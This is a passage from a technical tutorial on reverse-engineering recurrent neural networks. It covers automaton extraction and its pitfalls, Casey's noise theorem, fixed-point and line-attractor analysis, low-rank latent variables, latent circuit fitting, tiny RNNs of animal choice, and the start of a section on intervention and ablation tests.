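| 7 | On both sides of the output boundary for the first time | A and B |
| 10 | Original shape no longer visible | All A |
| 17 | Starting to spread over a two-dimensional sheet | A and B |
| 50 | Spread over the full range the network uses | A and B |

The copies agree for the first six steps, so anyone who watched only those steps would think they were in the same state. Meanwhile, the largest distance between them grows exponentially until they fill the available space. This sensitivity to the starting point is a defining feature of chaos.

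A finer grid doesn't solve the problem. Kolen also describes a system whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 equal cells, one step stretches each cell to twice its width, so its contents land in two cells. The same happens with any number of equal cells, so no equal division gives every cell a single successor.

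Taking a majority vote among the destinations hides this failure, because the automaton then looks deterministic. If the analyst keeps all the destinations, the automaton's transitions look random, although the network is deterministic. Kolen thought it was probably intractable in general to distinguish a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

The three-neuron network was constructed as an example, not trained on a task, so it proves that grouping can fail but not that it often does. Kolen also accepted extraction as a way of designing automata. An engineer who wants only the automaton and discards the network doesn't need the two to work in the same way.

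### A rotating dot and the choice of what to record

Kolen's second argument concerns the analyst's choice of categories. An observer watches a dot on a spinning wheel and, at regular intervals, writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. If the wheel turns 45 degrees between observations, the record is rrrrllll, repeated forever. Other speeds give runs of other lengths, but a run of r's and the run of l's that follows it never differ in length by more than one.

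Kolen collects these runs from wheels of many speeds and treats them as the sentences of a language. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because it would have to count the r's without limit. The language is context-free, so a finite automaton can recognise it if given a stack, which is a last-in, first-out memory.

Now suppose the observer divides the circle into three equal regions and writes r, c or l. The wheel that turns 45 degrees might give rrrcccll. Across all speeds, the three counts still differ by at most one. One stack can match two counts but not three, so this language is not context-free and belongs to a more complex class, the context-sensitive languages. Changing only how the observer divides the circle has made the behavior of the same wheels appear more complex.

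This argument is weaker for a single trained network. The unlimited counting comes from combining wheels of every speed, whereas a wheel that turns exactly 45 degrees needs only eight states with either set of regions. A trained network has fixed weights, and its own readout determines its outputs. The analyst still has some freedom when those outputs are continuous. For example, dividing a predicted probability into two ranges may give a different automaton from dividing it into three.

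### Clusters before any training

Extracted states can also mislead if they existed before training. In the late 1980s, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained recurrent networks to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, a small automaton that psychologists use in learning experiments. The hidden vectors formed clusters, which the researchers attributed to training.

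Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, showed that the hidden vectors of an untrained network can form clusters that match a grammar. He gave a two-neuron network random weights and ran it on every Reber string of up to eight letters. Its hidden vectors clustered by the last two letters, which also determine the state of the Reber automaton, so the clusters matched the grammar. A suitable readout could attach the right prediction to each cluster.

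The clusters form because the update brings hidden vectors closer together. Write F(h, x) for the next hidden vector. In a contracting network, there is a constant C below 1 such that any two vectors h and g satisfy

|F(h, x) − F(g, x)| ≤ C |h − g|

where the bars denote distance. Each shared input symbol therefore multiplies the distance by C or less. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this to prove that two histories with the same recent symbols lead to nearby vectors, whatever came earlier. For example, if 16 neurons have activations between 0 and 1, no two vectors are more than 4 apart. With C = 0.5, ten shared symbols reduce that distance to at most 4/1024, or about 0.004.

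Recurrent networks with small weights usually have contractive state updates, and training often starts from small weights. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková therefore recommend also extracting a model from the untrained network, and attributing to training only what the trained network does better than the untrained one.

Parity is a better test of whether contraction explains the extracted states than the Reber grammar, whose state can be determined from recent letters. A 1 followed by 100 zeros has odd parity and a string of 101 zeros has even parity, but their last 100 symbols are the same. A contracting network ends up with almost the same hidden vector for both strings, so it cannot reliably distinguish them. If a network still separates even from odd after such long strings, contraction can't be the explanation.

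### What Casey's theorem guarantees

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, gave the main theoretical reply to this criticism. He proved that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation despite noise must organise its hidden vectors to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation.

Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe Casey's noise in terms of ε-pseudo-orbits. In the standard definition, these are runs in which each hidden vector may miss the exact result of the update by any amount smaller than a fixed ε > 0:

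|hₜ₊₁ − F(hₜ, xₜ)| < ε

The network must classify each string correctly on all such runs. Its final vector must fall in an accept region for strings in the language and in a reject region for the others, and both regions must include their boundaries. Casey's justification was that digital computers always introduce rounding errors, and that a solution that fails because of them is of no interest.

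Even without noise, one hidden vector cannot represent two states of the smallest automaton, because some ending of the input requires different answers from those states. With noise, this must hold for every vector the network might reach, so the sets of vectors for different states never overlap. Each state also occupies a region of some thickness, because noise can move a vector anywhere within a distance of ε.

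Only a limited number of such regions fit in a bounded space. One tanh neuron, with values between −1 and 1, has room for about 100 states if ε is 0.01. Under these conditions, a network can recognise only languages that a finite automaton can recognise. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) fixes a technical error in Casey's original proof of this corollary. *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* (Maass and Orponen) also found that arbitrarily small noise reduces a broad class of systems to the power of finite automata.

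Casey's theorem excludes Kolen's chaotic example. If noise can produce every vector in a small ball, the network must give the same outputs from all of them on every continuation, but the outputs from Kolen's 1,000 vectors start to differ at step seven. Vectors may still spread out within the region for one state, as long as they don't leave it. The rotating dot doesn't meet Casey's conditions either, because nothing corrects a small error in its angle, and repeated errors eventually produce a wrong letter.

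The theorem takes the accept and reject regions as given, so it doesn't address the choice of categories. It also doesn't rule out clusters in untrained networks. A contracting network corrects small errors, so its clusters may be real states of a machine that remembers recent inputs, but they aren't evidence of learning.

Casey's conditions are also strict enough to exclude the parity network, although its exact update is correct on every string. Suppose it has read a single 1, so its hidden vector is (1, 0), and then reads only zeros. If noise lowers neuron 1 by 0.01 after each step, the readout falls from 1 to 0.5 after 50 steps and to 0 after 100. The network accumulates errors instead of correcting them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its states, even though they are real when the arithmetic is exact.

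Whether the noise has a maximum size also matters. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, proved that networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognise many languages that a finite automaton can. Gaussian noise is usually small but has no maximum, so it occasionally pushes the hidden vector into the wrong region. Over a long enough string, these jumps erase a bit that the network has to keep forever.

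### States that merge during training

Casey's theorem describes the structure a robust network must have, but not whether training produces such a network. van Rossem and Saxe tracked the hidden vectors of a 100-neuron ReLU network while it learned parity. They trained it on all strings of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. They treated two vectors as the same state if they were closer together than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors.

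The automaton first had only a few states, with random outputs, because the small starting weights kept the hidden vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree in which every string had its own state, while the network was memorising the training strings. As the training error reached zero, branches of the tree merged until every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer strings then fell suddenly, at all lengths at once.

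In all 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged, both vectors led to identical future outputs. This is strong evidence against accidental mergers, since only about half of randomly chosen pairs would have the same parity. The average distance between vectors never decreased during training, so shrinkage of the whole set, which would bring more vectors within the cutoff, can't fully explain the mergers.

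Their explanation starts with two strings that need the same answers after every continuation. Suppose the strings' hidden vectors are close and the network already answers correctly after one string. Moving the other string's vector closer to that string's vector will usually improve its answers, because the output changes smoothly with the hidden vector. Training can therefore merge the two vectors without any explicit reward for having fewer states.

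The theory describes this process for a nearby pair. Let d be their initial distance, q the initial average squared difference between their predicted outputs, and T the average squared difference between their correct outputs. Let N be the number of continuations in the training data, and r the speed at which training moves hidden vectors relative to the speed at which it changes the output map. With k = Nr, the final distance D satisfies

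D² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

where A = d² − kq/d² and B² = kT.

If the correct outputs differ after at least one continuation, B is positive, so D cannot be zero. If they agree after every continuation, B = 0. D² then equals A when A is positive, and when A is negative, D is zero and the vectors merge.

To see when A is negative, suppose that each application of the untrained update multiplies distances by about G, where G is below 1. Let m be the length of the shorter of the two strings and n the length of the shortest continuation. The requirement then becomes roughly

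C < N G^(n − m)

where C is now an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. Because G is below 1, longer strings make the right-hand side larger, and so do smaller starting weights. More training data makes N larger. In the experiments, the network generalised only with enough data and small enough starting weights. Otherwise it still fitted the training strings, but it kept the complete tree and guessed on longer ones.

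The formula applies only to pairs that are already close and ignores the effects of other vectors. Many pairs that should merge never do, possibly because they never come close enough. This failure to merge helps explain the redundant states in the final automaton. The researchers found similar behavior in tanh networks and on randomly generated automata with up to seven states.

Differences below the 1% cutoff could still matter, because small differences can grow, as they do in Kolen's example. If they doubled at every step, a difference of 1% would exceed a full standard deviation after seven steps. But the trained network answers correctly on strings of 10,000 symbols, so differences are very unlikely to grow like this across the output boundary.

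### Apparent states driven by noise

Other networks that seem to switch between states work differently. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre and colleagues trained networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch between hidden states at random and produce outputs with probabilities that depend on the state. The simplest of these hidden Markov models has two states, each of which produces its main output 99% of the time and has a 5% chance of switching to the other at each step. The network receives fresh Gaussian noise as input at every step and has to generate sequences with statistics similar to the hidden Markov model's.

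When the researchers removed the noise, every run settled at the same fixed point rather than at a separate one for each state. With noise, the hidden vector moved around a loop, slowing down in two regions that favoured different outputs. More noise made the loop wider.

Torre and colleagues mapped the loop by measuring residency time, the average number of steps before the most likely output changed. They started many short runs from the same hidden vector, each with different noise. They also counted how often the trend in the most likely output's score reversed before the change.

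| Zone | Residency time in steps | Reversals | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | About 5–20 | Lingers and moves back and forth |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 | About 2–4 | May leave for the other cluster |
| Transition | Less than 2 | Fewer than 1 | Moves quickly to the other cluster |

They then replaced some or all of the noise in runs from the same starting vector. Runs that began in a transition stayed close together, so noise had little effect once a switch was under way. Runs that began in a cluster moved apart, and some switched while others stayed there.

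Six "kick neurons", three for each direction, start the switches. Their total input is strongly negative in a cluster, close to zero in a kick zone and positive during a transition. They are ReLU neurons, so a little noise in the kick zone is enough to turn them on. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise. Each group excites one set of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

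The researchers tested this account by changing the running network while keeping the starting vector and noise the same. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise they receive from the larger groups, trapped the network in its current cluster. Doubling either one made the network overshoot the opposite cluster. The network continued to switch when they made similar changes to neurons outside the noise-accumulating groups. These results show that the kick neurons cause the switches, which the shape of the loop alone could not show.

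The clusters help predict the next few outputs, but the vectors within a cluster are not equivalent states. Two vectors can favour the same output while one is much closer to switching, so the same future noise can affect them differently. A two-state automaton leaves out the accumulated noise, which is continuous.

Counting clusters can also give the wrong number of hidden states. When Torre and colleagues used models with three, four or five states arranged in a row, the networks represented the intermediate output probabilities through the angle between the loop and the readout, without adding more slow regions to the loop.

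The time between switches could provide another test. In a hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the model has been there. The researchers describe the network's switching as nearly periodic, which suggests that its chance of leaving a state increases the longer it stays there. Comparing the full distributions of these times would show how closely the network matches the model.

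None of this contradicts Casey's theorem, because the network generates random sequences instead of classifying strings, and it uses unbounded noise as an input.

### Checking an extracted automaton

One practical check is to repeat the extraction with a finer grid. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained two-neuron tanh networks on small sets of strings from the Tomita languages. They divided the hidden vectors into accepting and rejecting regions, then kept splitting these regions, as in minimising a finite automaton. If every region eventually has just one successor for each symbol, the resulting automaton matches the network exactly. A computer can only approximate this process on a grid, so they compared the results from a coarser and a finer grid.

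| Language and stage of training | States on 200 × 200 grid | States on 500 × 500 grid | States in smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 passes | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 passes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, after 200 passes | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 passes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

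The last column includes rejecting states. Every network in the table had learned its training strings, but several automata kept growing as the grid became finer, which suggests that no finite automaton describes those networks. After 10,000 passes, the automata extracted from the networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 still grew with finer grids. For language 4, the change to a four-state automaton happened in a single pass that moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004.

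Visible clusters are a less reliable guide. The hidden vectors of the network for language 5 formed no obvious clusters, but the finer grid gave a seven-state automaton. A coarse grid can therefore also make a finite-state network look more complicated than it is.

Grids become impractical with many neurons, but other checks still work.

| Check | Evidence for learned discrete states | Warning sign |
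|---|---|---|
| Look at all destinations before taking a majority vote | Each group has one destination per symbol | Groups keep splitting, however small they are |
| Nudge the hidden vector, then give both runs the same inputs | The difference shrinks or has no effect on later outputs | The difference grows until the outputs disagree |
| Change old symbols but keep recent ones | The network still distinguishes histories when the task requires it | The hidden vectors become almost identical |
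| Repeat the extraction before training | The trained network's states fit the task much better | The untrained network has the same states |
| Remove noise, or repeat an input that should leave the state unchanged | Different states stay separate | All runs settle in the same place |

These checks detect different problems. A brief nudge would not show that the clusters Torre and colleagues found are artefacts, because small differences tend to shrink there. Removing the noise does show this, because every run then settles at one fixed point. An untrained contracting network may pass the nudge test on strings of any length, so only the comparison with training shows that its clusters were not learned.

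## Finding continuous state variables from the dynamics

Some networks have no finite set of states to extract. For example, a network might receive a number at each step and have to output the total so far. Any two different totals, even 2.5 and 2.51, require different outputs, so the hidden vectors that store them are not equivalent states. A network that must reproduce the size of an earlier pulse or track the direction an animal is facing also needs a continuous range of states. Sorting hidden vectors into groups can only approximate such a variable. The alternative is to study how hidden vectors move and look for a line, surface or ring on which they can rest.

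### Searching for fixed points

A network has to keep a stored value even when its input is uninformative, so the natural places to look for the value are fixed points, the hidden vectors that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012; journal version 2013) gave a practical method for finding them in networks with hundreds of neurons. The method has six steps, in which F(h, x) is again the next hidden vector.

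1. Choose an input x to hold constant. For a network that receives brief pulses, this is usually zero.
2. Run the network on ordinary inputs and record many hidden vectors to use as starting points.
3. From each starting point, adjust h to make q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|² as small as possible. The weights stay as they are.
4. Keep the points where q is zero to within numerical error, which are fixed points, and those where q is merely very small, which are slow points.
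5. At each of these points, compute the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in neuron i's next activation per small change in neuron j's current one.
6. Find the Jacobian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

F(h, x) − h is the network's movement in one step, so q is half the squared speed. Running the network until it settles would find only the fixed points that attract nearby vectors. For example, the latch a' = tanh(2a + x) has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96 when x is 0. Every run ends at −0.96 or 0.96 unless it starts at exactly 0, but minimising q can find all three. The middle point matters because it is the boundary between the two memories.

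With one neuron, the Jacobian is the slope of the update, which is also its only eigenvalue. At −0.96 and 0.96 the slope is 0.17, so a small error shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small error doubles.

In a larger network, each eigenvector is a pattern of activity across the neurons. Each step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ, so after k steps the displacement has been scaled by λᵏ. If λ is between 0 and 1, the displacement halves every ln 0.5 / ln λ steps.

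| Eigenvalue | Effect on a small displacement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves in one step |
| 0.99 | Halves in about 69 steps |
| 1 | Stays the same |
| 1.1 | Doubles in about 7 steps |
| Complex pair of size 1 and angle 45° | Circles the fixed point every 8 steps |

A memory that lasts hundreds of steps therefore needs an eigenvalue very close to 1, unless the network keeps correcting errors, as the latch does. Sussillo and Barak used the same method on continuous-time networks, where a lasting memory has an eigenvalue of 0 instead of 1.

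The arrangement of the fixed points suggests what kind of variable the network stores. Separate stable points, called point attractors, can store a choice among a few values. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. Each point on the line has one eigenvalue near 1, for movement along the line, and the others are smaller. The hidden vector therefore returns to the line after a sideways push but keeps its new position after a push along it. That position can store a running total. If the line closes into a ring, the position is an angle. Complex eigenvalues produce rotation, and the stored quantity is then a phase that advances at every step.

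### Bits, oscillations and the last two inputs

Sussillo and Barak found all three kinds of memory in trained networks. One network of 1,000 neurons had to store three independent bits, each set to +1 or −1 by pulses on its own input. From 600 starting points, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were point attractors, one for each combination of bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The remaining 16 were saddles, which attract the hidden vector from every direction except one. When the researchers gradually increased the size of a pulse that should flip one bit, the hidden vector came closer to the saddle and then crossed to the new memory.

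A second network, with 200 neurons, received a constant input specifying one of 51 frequencies and had to produce a sine wave at that frequency. The search for fixed points had to hold the input at its actual value, because each input creates its own fixed point. For every input, the network had a fixed point with two unstable directions in the middle of the oscillation. The complex eigenvalues at this point predicted the frequency accurately, even though the hidden vector stayed far from it throughout.

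The third network, with 100 neurons, received pulses of varying size and had to output the average of the last two, which requires storing two numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At every point on the sheet, two eigenvalues were close to the value at which a displacement persists, and displacements in the other 98 directions died out quickly. Only two of the points were true fixed points. When the network ran without input for 1,000 seconds, the hidden vector drifted slowly across the sheet, but an ordinary trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered for the task. A search that accepted only exact fixed points would have missed both variables.

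The sheet also stayed in roughly the same place when Sussillo and Barak added a small amount of random noise to the recurrent weights, although the slow points became faster and the output drifted more.

### What a line of fixed points leaves open

A line attractor shows where a network could store a continuous value, but the network may not use it that way. In the parity network, for example, every vector (a, 0) with a between 0 and 1 is a fixed point when the input is 0, and the eigenvalue along this line is exactly 1. The line could store any number from 0 to 1, but the network rests only at the two ends because it starts at 0 and each input of 1 replaces p with 1 − p.

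With the input held at 1, the only fixed point is (1.5, 0.5), where p is one half. Its nonzero eigenvalue is −1, so a displacement from the point changes sign at every step, which is the flip between even and odd. The network never visits this point on ordinary strings, but the eigenvalue there describes half of its algorithm, the update for input 1. We need both inputs to recover the full update, and we need to know which vectors occur to see that the variable has two values.

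Fixed points can also be insufficient for identifying a network's state variables. The network in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* has only one fixed point but still appears to switch between discrete states, and some networks hold a short-term memory without using fixed points.

### A running sentiment score

The best-known continuous variable in a language task comes from *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three combinations of neurons accounted for about 90% of the variation in its hidden vector. In an untrained network, the variation was spread over many more combinations.

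Minimising q gave about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. The main direction of the curve matched the readout, so points further along it gave more favourable predictions. When the researchers started the network from hidden vectors it had visited and gave it no further input, its hidden vector almost stopped changing within a few steps. The hidden vector was therefore usually close to the curve during ordinary reading.

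They next measured how long the network could store a position. The time constant of an eigenvalue is

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

which is the number of steps a displacement takes to fall to about 37% of its size. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two around 100. An average review has about 175 words. Over that length, a displacement with a time constant of 1,000 keeps about 84% of its size, while one with a time constant of 100 keeps about 17%.

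To find out what moves the position, the researchers used the Jacobian with respect to the input, which gives the immediate push from each word. Only part of this push lasts. The left eigenvector of the slowest direction gives the weights for measuring that part, and the right eigenvector gives the direction in which the hidden vector moves as a result. Positive and negative words gave measurements of opposite sign and neutral words gave values near zero, all along the curve. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve. Since λ is close to 1, the contributions of separate words add up, and the update is approximately

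new position = old position + sentiment of the word

This is good evidence that position along the curve is a running sentiment score. One can read it from the hidden vector, and its update follows approximately from the trained weights. Much the same mechanism appeared in four kinds of recurrent network and three collections of reviews, although a simple network trained on Yelp reviews also had an unstable oscillation. The study did not include an experiment that moved a running network's state along the curve and checked the later outputs, so the intervention requirement remained untested.

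The linear description is also only approximate. It predicted the next hidden vector with an error of about 10%. When the researchers used it to process whole reviews, these errors accumulated and accuracy was much worse. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. Adding up word scores is therefore nearly enough for the task, but the linearised network does not do this accurately enough to replace the LSTM.

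A running score has the same total in any word order, so it cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that shuffling the words of Yelp reviews reduced a GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to roughly the level of a model that ignores word order. Some other part of the GRU's hidden vector therefore had to store context.

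They first trained a network on an invented language in which one word doubled the sentiment of the next word and another reversed the sentiment of the next four. The doubling word pushed the hidden vector off the line attractor for one step, and the reversing word pushed it off for four. While the vector was off the line, words affected the score differently than they did on it.

In the network trained on real reviews, a search for words that changed the input Jacobian picked out "not", "never" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning". These modifiers pushed the hidden vector off the line, and it returned within 5 to 10 steps. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in these displacements, with words like "not" in one part of the plane and words like "extremely" in another. Adding such modifiers to simple word-counting models recovered more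 than 90% of the GRU's advantage over them.

The sentiment score alone therefore doesn't meet the updating requirement. After "not", the same score and the same next word lead to a different new score, so the network's state variables must also include the recent context. Looking for the slowest direction, or the directions with the most variation, would have missed this context. The sideways movements did not show up in the two combinations of neurons that varied most.

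*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* explains that networks sorting text into N classes tend to keep N − 1 scores, because only the relative evidence matters. It describes the fixed points as forming a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

### Reading variables from low-rank weights

Fixed-point analysis works from the network's movement. Sometimes the recurrent weights show directly which combinations of neurons matter. If m and n are lists of numbers, one for each neuron, m nᵀ denotes the table whose entry in row i and column j is mᵢ nⱼ. Suppose that W equals one such table. Then W h is m multiplied by the weighted sum n·h, and the update becomes

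h' = f(m (n·h) + V x + b)

The old hidden vector now matters only through the single number κ = n·h. Multiplying both sides by n gives the update for that number:

κ' = n·f(m κ + V x + b)

This equation contains only κ, the input and fixed weights, so κ meets the updating requirement exactly. If W is a sum of K such tables, there are K numbers, one for each n, whose updates depend on one another. The smallest possible K is the rank of W. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) defines the latent variables of a low-rank network in this way, and *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) shows that K of them fully describe the collective activity of a network without input.

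The recurrent weights of the parity network have this form:

W = (1, 1)ᵀ (1, −2)

with m = (1, 1) and n = (1, −2). The candidate variable κ is therefore h1 − 2h2, the same p as before, and this time finding it required no knowledge of the task.

When the rank is above one, the individual variables are less certain, because the same W can be written with n₁ + n₂ and n₁ − n₂ in place of n₁ and n₂, with suitable changes to the m's. The weights determine the set of combinations the network carries forward, but not which two of them to treat as the state variables.

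Latent variables can describe more of a network's dynamics than its fixed points do. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) trained a rank-two network to store two bits. A fixed-point search would find the network's four memories, but the two latent variables also describe the paths it takes between them.

Trained weights are rarely low-rank, though they may contain a low-rank part that accounts for most of the computation. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, analyzed networks whose weights are the sum of a low-rank part and a random part. In large tanh networks with a rank-one part, κ settles at one of two opposite values if the overlap between m and n is large enough. As the random weights get stronger, κ shrinks, and eventually the activity becomes chaotic. They also designed rank-two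 networks that add up one of two inputs, depending on context.

Finding the low-rank part by keeping only the strongest components of W can greatly overstate the number of variables, as Valente, Pillow and Ostojic found in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*. They trained ordinary networks to report the average sign of one of two noisy signals, with a context cue indicating which one. Approximating W directly required a rank of 4 or 5 to reproduce the networks' activity well, but a new rank-one network fitted to the recorded activity did about as well. One likely reason is that strong weights may act on patterns of activity that never occur.

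The fitted network suggested that two groups of neurons each handled one of the two contexts. These groups were not apparent in the original network's weights, but silencing either group in that network impaired performance in only one context, as predicted.

A fitted network can reproduce the activity closely without having the right connections. Valente and colleagues tested their method on networks whose low-rank weights they knew. For the context task, the correlation between the fitted and true weights was only 0.57, but it rose to 0.99 after they removed the parts of each n that cannot affect the activity. For a task that involved comparing two stimuli across a delay, the correlation was 0.39 before this removal and 0.63 after it, although the fitted network reproduced the activity with an R² of 0.98.

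The small number of variables in these studies also reflects how simple the tasks were. When Valente and colleagues trained networks to recall the K-th most recent of a series of positive and negative pulses, the rank the networks needed grew in proportion to K.

### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

A low-rank variable need not have an obvious meaning. Langdon and Engel, in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fit a small network whose nodes have meanings from the start. Their latent circuit has its own hidden vector z, recurrent weights and outputs. A table Q translates its activity into that of the large network:

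h ≈ Q z

Fitting adjusts Q and the circuit's weights together so that the circuit reproduces the large network's activity and performs the task. If the fit is exact, Qᵀ W Q equals the circuit's recurrent weights. Comparing the two is a useful check because the fitting procedure never uses W.

Langdon and Engel applied the method to a 50-neuron network that judged either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. A brief cue at the start of each trial indicated which to judge, so the network had to store the context. The latent circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, colour, motion and choice. It accounted for 96% of the variation in the large network's activity on new trials, and its weights had a correlation of 0.89 with Qᵀ W Q.

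In the circuit, the node for each context inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature. Weakening the matching pattern of connections in the large network let irrelevant colours influence its choices on motion trials, as expected from the circuit. Fits to the same network from different random starting points agreed closely, although separately trained networks varied more.

The same study shows that a variable can be decodable but have little effect. A linear probe found strong information about motion even on trials where motion was irrelevant, which seemed to contradict the inhibition. But pushing the activity along the probe's direction hardly changed the network's choices, while an equally large push along the latent circuit's motion direction did change them.

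The method's main limitation is that the analyst chooses the nodes. With eight nodes tied to known inputs and outputs, the fit can show how context, colour, motion and choice interact, but an unexpected ninth variable would appear only as unexplained activity. A circuit that works differently from the network can also fit its activity well, so Langdon and Engel consider perturbation tests essential. Also, not every node is a memory, since the colour and motion nodes mostly reflect a stimulus that is still present, while the context nodes have to hold the cue across a delay.

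These assumptions matter more when the large network is a brain. In recordings from two monkeys doing the same task, the circuit's directions accounted for only 11% and 7% of the total variation in activity. The researchers found that irrelevant features were also suppressed in the monkeys, but the suppression was weaker when they removed the connections between latent nodes from the model, so the conclusion depended partly on the model's form.

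### Networks with one to four units

Hidden variables are much easier to find when the network's state consists of only one or two numbers. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained GRUs to predict the choices of individual animals and people. In a typical task, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the action more likely to earn a reward changes without warning. The network receives the last action and its outcome, and predicts the next choice.

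Ji-An and colleagues compared these networks with more than 30 standard models from psychology. Networks with two units best predicted the choices of monkeys on this task and of rats on a two-stage version. For mice on a more complicated version, the best networks had four units. In each case, the network predicted choices better than every standard model with the same number of variables. Adding units often didn't improve the predictions, which suggests that the animals' choices depended on only a few summaries of the past. For people doing tasks with more options, networks with 5 to 20 units described the choices best.

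With one unit, the whole state corresponds to a preference between the two actions:

L = ln(probability of action 1 / probability of action 2)

One can plot the change in L against its current value, with a separate curve for each combination of action and outcome. A fixed point is a value of L where a curve crosses zero. For one monkey, a lack of reward moved the preference towards indifference. In a model that infers which action is currently better, a failure of one action would instead count as evidence for the other. The curves also bent, so the size of the adjustment depended on the current preference.

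The two-unit network that predicted a monkey's choices had a line attractor and followed an unexpected rule. When an action went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the other action instead of towards zero. The researchers added this rule to a standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. This is a stronger result than a good fit alone because the rule also helped outside the network.

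The same plots can show that a proposed variable is incomplete. Ji-An and colleagues also analysed a larger network that had learned to earn rewards itself. Its preference, L, changed much as it would in a model that estimates which option is better, but the same L and input could lead to several slightly different changes. The network therefore stored more about its history than L.

Small networks need a lot of data for each individual. On the animal tasks, they needed 500 to 3,000 trials to outperform the standard models. For one mouse, this requirement fell from 3,000 trials to 350 when a large network was trained on all the animals and a small one was then trained to imitate the large one's predictions.

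### Making each stored variable costly

Even when the number of units is fixed in advance, each unit can still mix several quantities. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues penalize the network for the information it carries forward. At every step, each of its five variables passes through a bottleneck that multiplies it by a number and adds random noise. The penalty is zero when the output is pure noise and rises as more information gets through. Each variable also has its own small update network, with further bottlenecks on the inputs. Training closes the bottlenecks that don't improve predictions enough to offset the penalty.

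Miller and colleagues tested the design on choices from artificial agents whose variables they knew. One agent kept a value Q for each of two actions. After choosing an action and receiving a reward r of 0 or 1, it updated that action's value to

Q' = 0.7 Q + 0.3 r

and left the other unchanged. The factor of 0.7 is an eigenvalue, so the influence of an old reward halves after about two further choices of the same action. After training on 1,000 sessions of 500 choices, the network kept two of its five variables open. They closely followed the agent's two values, apart from a shift in their zero point, and each changed only when the agent chose the corresponding action. The other three stayed near zero.

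Another agent also used two variables, but one tracked the average reward and the other a preference between the actions. The network recovered these variables too, so it distinguished two agents that had the same number of variables but different update rules, which counting dimensions could not do. It predicted the choices of real rats about as well as the best hand-designed model and an unrestricted recurrent network did.

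The number of open variables depends on the penalty the researcher sets on information. A high penalty may close a variable that has a small but real influence, while a low penalty may leave several variables mixed together. For the artificial agents, researchers could compare the result with a known answer. For an animal, a variable that stays open over a wide range of penalties is a better candidate than one that appears at a single setting. It is still a variable in a model of the animal's choices, and finding it in the brain requires recordings or interventions.

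## Testing a proposed state variable by intervention

Suppose we add a third neuron to the parity network:

h3' = ReLU(h1 − 2h2)

This neuron always holds the parity from just before the latest input, so a probe can read that parity from it perfectly. But it has no outgoing weights, so changing its value affects no later output. Recordings can't show that the neuron is unused, because its value always matches one that the network uses. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* gives a similar warning about brain recordings, where intermediate results of a calculation may correlate with the variable a researcher wants to decode.

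To find out what a network uses, we have to change its hidden vector while it runs and check the later outputs. The weakest test is to remove a neuron and see whether the outputs get worse, and the strongest is to swap a variable's value between two runs and predict every output that follows.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component, usually by holding it at zero. If we hold neuron 2 of the parity network at zero, the network becomes a running counter, just as it did when pruning cut neuron 2's connections to neuron 1 and the readout. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1 it outputs 1, 1, 2, 3 instead of 1, 1, 0, 1.

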